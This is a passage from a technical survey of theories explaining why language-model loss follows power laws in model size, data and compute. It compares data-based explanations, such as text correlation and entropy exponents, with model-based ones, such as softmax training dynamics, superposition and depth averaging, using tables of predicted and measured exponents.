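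The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that converts average loss into accuracy, even though the logistic curve was given the true average loss at the later point. But Hu and colleagues attribute only about 10% of the improvement, or 0.16 points, to the token losses, and the rest to using a flexible network and the earlier accuracies. Averaging the token losses therefore discards some useful information, but this was not the older method's main weakness. The experiment tested predictions of accuracy, so it does not show that token losses improve forecasts of the loss itself.

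### Noise and the choice of curve

Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, and they acknowledged that a sudden drop in loss on a single token might be noise. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen followed a million tokens through five training runs. They found that sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual tokens were "surprisingly consistent" between runs, especially for common tokens. Random variation therefore cannot explain all the jumps.

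Jumps between model sizes are less certain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that performance on the same task could improve smoothly or abruptly with size, depending on the random seed, which sets a run's starting values and other random choices. Near some sizes, the runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, and the share of successes changed gradually. With one run per size, this gradual change looks like a sudden gain. The same pattern appeared in loss as in accuracy, although the paper studied particular tasks, not ordinary text.

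Learning looks more orderly than it is when researchers group only the tokens that show clear trends. The criteria that Xia and colleagues used covered only about 60% of tokens, and the perplexity of many others fluctuated too much to classify.

Even perfect measurements of the average loss could not show whether individual tokens improve in steps or gradually. Suppose each token has its own time scale τ, and the share of tokens with τ longer than t falls as t^(−0.3). If each token's reducible loss drops from 1 to 0 at time τ, the average falls as t^(−0.3). If each token's loss decays gradually as e^(−t/τ), the average at large t is about 0.90 × t^(−0.3), which has the same exponent. The gradual decay also looks like a step on a logarithmic time axis, because most of the drop happens within a factor of about 20 in t.

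## Theories of why the loss follows a power law

Measurements on single tokens do not explain why the average loss follows a power law. Some theories attribute it to power laws in the training data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) call this a leading hypothesis in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Others attribute the power law to the model and how it learns.

### Power laws inherited from the data

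The quantization model belongs to the first group because it assumes that the frequencies of skills follow a power law. An older, geometric theory, from Sharma and Kaplan's *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), treats a network as approximating a smooth function on a d-dimensional surface called the data manifold. Photographs of a turning cup, for example, have millions of pixels but vary mainly with one angle.

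Suppose that N parameters let a network divide the surface into about N cells and fit a flat piece to the function in each. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows as the square of the cell's width, and the reducible loss grows as the square of that error. Therefore

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

A higher dimension gives a smaller exponent because filling the surface takes many more cells. The exponent of 0.35 from the refit of the Chinchilla data would mean a surface of about 11 dimensions, while Kaplan's 0.076 would mean about 53. Without an independent estimate of the dimension, the theory fits either exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also points out that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold, so it is unclear what the surface would be for text.

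Bahri and colleagues distinguished two regimes in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). In the variance-limited regime, either the dataset size D or the model's width is fixed, and the other is already so large that only random variation remains. The loss then approaches its limit as 1/D or 1/width, whatever the data. In the resolution-limited regime, the scarce quantity determines how much detail the model can capture, and the exponent depends on the data. If the importance of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−a), with a above 1, and a model captures the first n patterns, the total importance of the patterns it misses is proportional to n^(−(a−1)). The exponents for language are far below 1, so in this scheme language models are in the resolution-limited regime.

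### Predicting the data exponent from statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. It proposes that more training text lets a model use words from further back.

One property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. For each pair of vocabulary tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the difference between how often the two occur n positions apart and how often they would if they were independent. The largest singular value of the matrix of these differences measures the strongest correlation at that distance. This value falls roughly as n^(−β).

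The other property is H_n, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls toward a limit H_∞, and the gap between them shrinks as n^(−γ). This is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis with a constant. In this theory, β and γ describe the text and are not exponents of a loss law.

The prediction takes three steps:

1. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise.
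2. The furthest useful distance is therefore n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is about H at n*, so L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Ten times as much text extends the useful distance by a factor of 3.7 and lowers the reducible loss by 35%.

The third step assumes that the model quickly learns to use nearby tokens. If its remaining error within the useful distance falls only as D^(−δ), with δ below γ/(2β), δ becomes the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption on TinyStories for distances of up to 12 tokens, and the error fell faster than the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models.

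#### Predicted and measured exponents

They trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers on TinyStories, and GPT-2-style models on WikiText-103. Most models had about 98 million parameters, and they tried larger ones to make sure that model size was not limiting the loss. The measured ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for fits to the smallest training sets, and the other uncertainties are standard errors.

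| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | |

The agreement is good, and no constant was adjusted to produce it. The theory also implies that the loss at each position n, multiplied by n^γ, should depend only on D/n^(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this more detailed prediction by rescaling the curves for different positions, which then nearly coincided.

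The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Nobody can count the continuations of long passages directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The prediction therefore requires at least one good model of the text. On WikiText-103, they estimated γ from three points and β from six, all at distances of at most 32 tokens, because the correlations fall at a different rate beyond that. For the Llama-style model, the curves coincided best with a β of about 0.65. With that value, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the measured loss curve still agreed with 0.185.

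Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted the total loss without a floor, which lowers the exponent. Rosenfeld and colleagues included a floor and found a data exponent of 0.74 on WikiText-103. The two studies used different tokens and training settings, but the gap is large enough that the 0.141 should not be compared directly with exponents from additive laws.

### Exponents fixed by the model and its training

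Liu and Gore explain the power law without assuming one in the data. Their formula for the loss combines mechanisms from three separate papers:

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The text and the network's design affect the four constants but not the exponents.

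#### Training time and the softmax

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Σ e^(y_j)

To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must raise that token's score far above the others. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a one-layer network can learn to do this. A "student" network learned to match the probabilities of a fixed "teacher". They assumed that the student's weights already point in the right directions and only need to grow.

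Let s be the spread of the student's scores. With only two possible tokens and a teacher that always picks the one with the higher score, the student's loss is large only when the two scores are almost tied. The share of such near ties falls as 1/s, and so does the average loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/s², which sets the speed of learning:

L ≈ c/s

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s²

The second equation gives s ∝ τ^(1/3), so L ∝ τ^(−1/3). As the model becomes more confident, it learns from fewer examples, and halving the loss takes eight times as much training. In simulations, the loss and its slope fell as s grew with exponents of 1.15 and 2.26 instead of 1 and 2, which would make the exponent for time about 0.35 instead of 1/3.

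The argument applies only when the teacher's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. When they were nearly uniform, the loss fell roughly exponentially. For a vocabulary of realistic size, the power law should begin when the spread of the scores reaches about 4.55. Liu and colleagues estimated that matching the entropy of text requires a spread of at least 6.87. If 6.87 were the true target, the spread would grow from 4.55 to 6.87 while training time grew by a factor of only 3.4.

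Real models follow the predicted law for longer than that. In the Pythia models, the loss kept falling at close to the predicted rate after the spread had stopped growing. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the directions of the weights. They saw the same behavior in simulations with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, but have not derived it. The experiments therefore support the one-third law beyond what the solved equations explain.

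#### Width and overlapping features

The term for width comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). A model represents each feature, such as a token or concept, as a vector of m numbers. At most m vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so to represent more than m features, a model has to let some of their vectors overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause errors, because activating one feature also slightly activates others.

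When there are far more vectors than dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. For 50,000 vectors, this minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width roughly halves this source of error.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea with small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. They used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. When overlap was weak, the networks represented only the most common features. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the theories based on data. When overlap was strong, the loss fell as roughly 1/m for many different frequency distributions.

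If the frequency of the k-th feature falls as k^(−a), the exponent for width under strong superposition was close to the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1). The exponent therefore stays near 1 unless feature frequencies fall steeply, with a above 1.5. Liu and colleagues found that a is close to 1 for tokens, well below that threshold.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) reached a different result in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, using a model that predicts each word from the previous one. For *a* above 1, their equations imply an error that falls with width *m* as *m*^(−(*a*−1)), but for *a* below 1, widening the model hardly helps until the width is a fixed share of the vocabulary. They measured *a* in two collections of text and found values of 0.935 and 0.944. Their word vectors are random and fixed, while a language model can learn to arrange its vectors so that the overlaps do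 less harm.

Liu and colleagues tested the 1/m scaling in four families of real models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Overlaps measured in the output layer also fell roughly as 1/m. But wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the measurements support this account of the output layer but do not identify what causes the loss to scale in the rest of the network.

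#### Depth and the combined exponents

The term for depth is based on the assumption that many layers do similar work and that their errors partly cancel. If ℓ layers make independent errors, the squared error of their average falls as 1/ℓ. Liu and Gore also describe an alternative in which the layers are small steps along a smooth path and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³, but they report that real models fit the averaging account better.

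Since N is about 12m²ℓ, a network that is 1% wider must have 2% fewer layers to keep N the same. The width term then shrinks by 1% and the depth term grows by 2%. At the best shape these changes cancel, so the width term is twice the depth term. Width and depth therefore stay in proportion as N increases, each growing as N^(1/3). The width and depth terms both shrink as N^(−1/3).

If the batch size and learning rate are constant and the model trains on each text once, D is proportional to τ. This gives the law that Liu and Gore fitted to the DeepMind and StepFun runs, in which the exponents for N and D are both one third.

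Along the compute frontier, N and D both grow as C^(1/2), so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times the compute. On this frontier, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

For the DeepMind runs, Liu and Gore estimate that the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. At that ratio, a model with a billion parameters would have about 27 layers and a width of 1,750. Any ratio of width to layers from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, which fits OpenAI's 2020 finding that shape matters little.

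The exponents of one third depend on how developers scale their models. If a developer increased only the width, the width term would fall as N^(−1/2) while the depth term stayed the same. Larger runs also tend to use larger batches, so D grows somewhat faster than τ. For example, if the batch size grew as D^0.4 and the learning rate as the square root of the batch size, the data exponent would be 0.27.

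Liu and Gore also infer that, once the supply of unique text is large and varied enough, the number of training steps limits pretraining more than that supply does. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues support this only for the first few passes over the same text.

### Random walks on a graph without power laws

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (January 2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov tested whether power laws in the data are necessary for the loss to follow a power law. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, giving each pair of nodes the same chance of being connected. Each step of a random walk on the graph moves from the current node to any of its neighbors with equal probability. Each node is a token, so the walk produces a sequence for a language model to predict.

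These sequences have no power laws. All nodes have similar numbers of neighbors, about 13 on average, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially. The lowest possible loss is about 2.6 nats, because even a perfect predictor has to guess among the neighbors.

The losses of two-layer transformers trained on the walks still followed power laws. The reducible loss fell as about N^(−1.03) when D was fixed and as D^(−0.75) when N was fixed. Power laws fit the losses better than the best exponential curves did, with squared errors about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

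A power law in D alone would have been unsurprising, because a program that counts how often each step occurs has a reducible loss that falls as 1/D, as expected in the variance-limited regime. The result for model size is harder to explain with the quantization model. If learning one edge is one skill, all the skills are equally common, and the loss should fall linearly with the number of skills learned.

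Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences more like real text. They used random walks based on how often pairs of tokens occur together in English, then text generated by small transformers, and finally real web pages.

| Training sequences | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Token pairs from English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
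| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The experiment refutes the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data, but not the weaker claim that the structure of text determines the exponents of language models. The exponents in the table vary a great deal with the data, which fits the weaker claim better than the idea that exponents are universal. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open the possibility that power laws develop inside the network during training, even when the data has none.

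The exact values are less certain than the shape of the curves. Results on the random graphs depended on a careful search for training settings, and the fitted exponents changed with the range of runs included in the fit. A different training setup on the same collection of web text gave exponents of 0.35 for N and 0.51 for D.

### Where the theories make different predictions

If the data determines the exponent, different texts should have different exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText-103, while Liu and Gore expect one third for both once training is well advanced. The experiments with filtered web text found different exponents, whereas the refits with exponents of one third found that a common value describes several sets of runs. Lavie and colleagues warn that exponents can depend on how the data is processed and how the network learns,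 and that the form of the law may itself be an artifact of overly restrictive fits.

Liu and Gore reply that Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents describe early training, when the model's probabilities are still spread over many tokens. Later, they say, as the probabilities become concentrated, the softmax determines the exponent, which rises toward one third. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that their largest runs used only a few tens of tokens of context, and that their theory is untested at the scale of commercial models.

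The missing floor could also reconcile the numbers, because the slope of the total loss depends on how much of it is reducible. A true exponent of one third would look like 0.185 if 55% of the loss were reducible, and like 0.141 if 42% were. The measured exponent for TinyStories also declines as larger training sets are added, as it would if the curve were bending toward a floor, though Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this decline to the limited context of their models. A floor would not by itself explain why the rescaled curves for different positions coincide, so their theory has some support that does not depend on the value of the exponent.

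Liu and colleagues reasonably defend the one-third law against Kaplan's much smaller data exponent, 0.095, by pointing out that Kaplan's fit had no loss floor. The exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 they cite from Baidu's 2017 paper are weaker support, because they came from translation models of fixed size and described the share of wrong tokens rather than cross-entropy.

In both theories, the architecture can change the exponent, but for different reasons. Under Cagnetta's theory, all networks that learn quickly from nearby tokens share an exponent, and networks that learn more slowly from them have smaller ones. Liu and Gore's exponents should stay the same under most changes to a transformer, but not if the softmax is replaced or the directions of the weights are adjusted in a better way. Gundlach and colleagues found that small LSTMs had a smaller compute exponent than transformers. LSTMs normally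 use the same softmax, so Liu and Gore would have to attribute the difference to the rest of the network. Cagnetta and colleagues could naturally explain it by LSTMs' poor use of distant tokens, though single-layer LSTMs are a limited test.

The random-walk paper's runs on real text don't fit the inverse-width law well. With the number of layers fixed, the parameter count N grows between linearly and quadratically with the width m, depending on how much of the model is the token table. A loss that falls as 1/m should therefore have an exponent between 0.5 and 1 for N, but the measured exponents were 0.50 with one setup and 0.35 with the other. Liu and Gore could reply that their law applies only to large, well-trained models, while the models in these runs had two layers and a short context.

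Cagnetta's formula comes closest to predicting an exponent in advance, because anyone can apply it to a new text, though estimating γ requires a trained model. Liu and Gore's values require no measurement, but were published after Hoffmann's fit had given a data exponent of 0.28 and its replication had given 0.37. Neither theory predicts the coefficients, so neither can yet replace the small training runs that developers use to forecast the loss of a large run.
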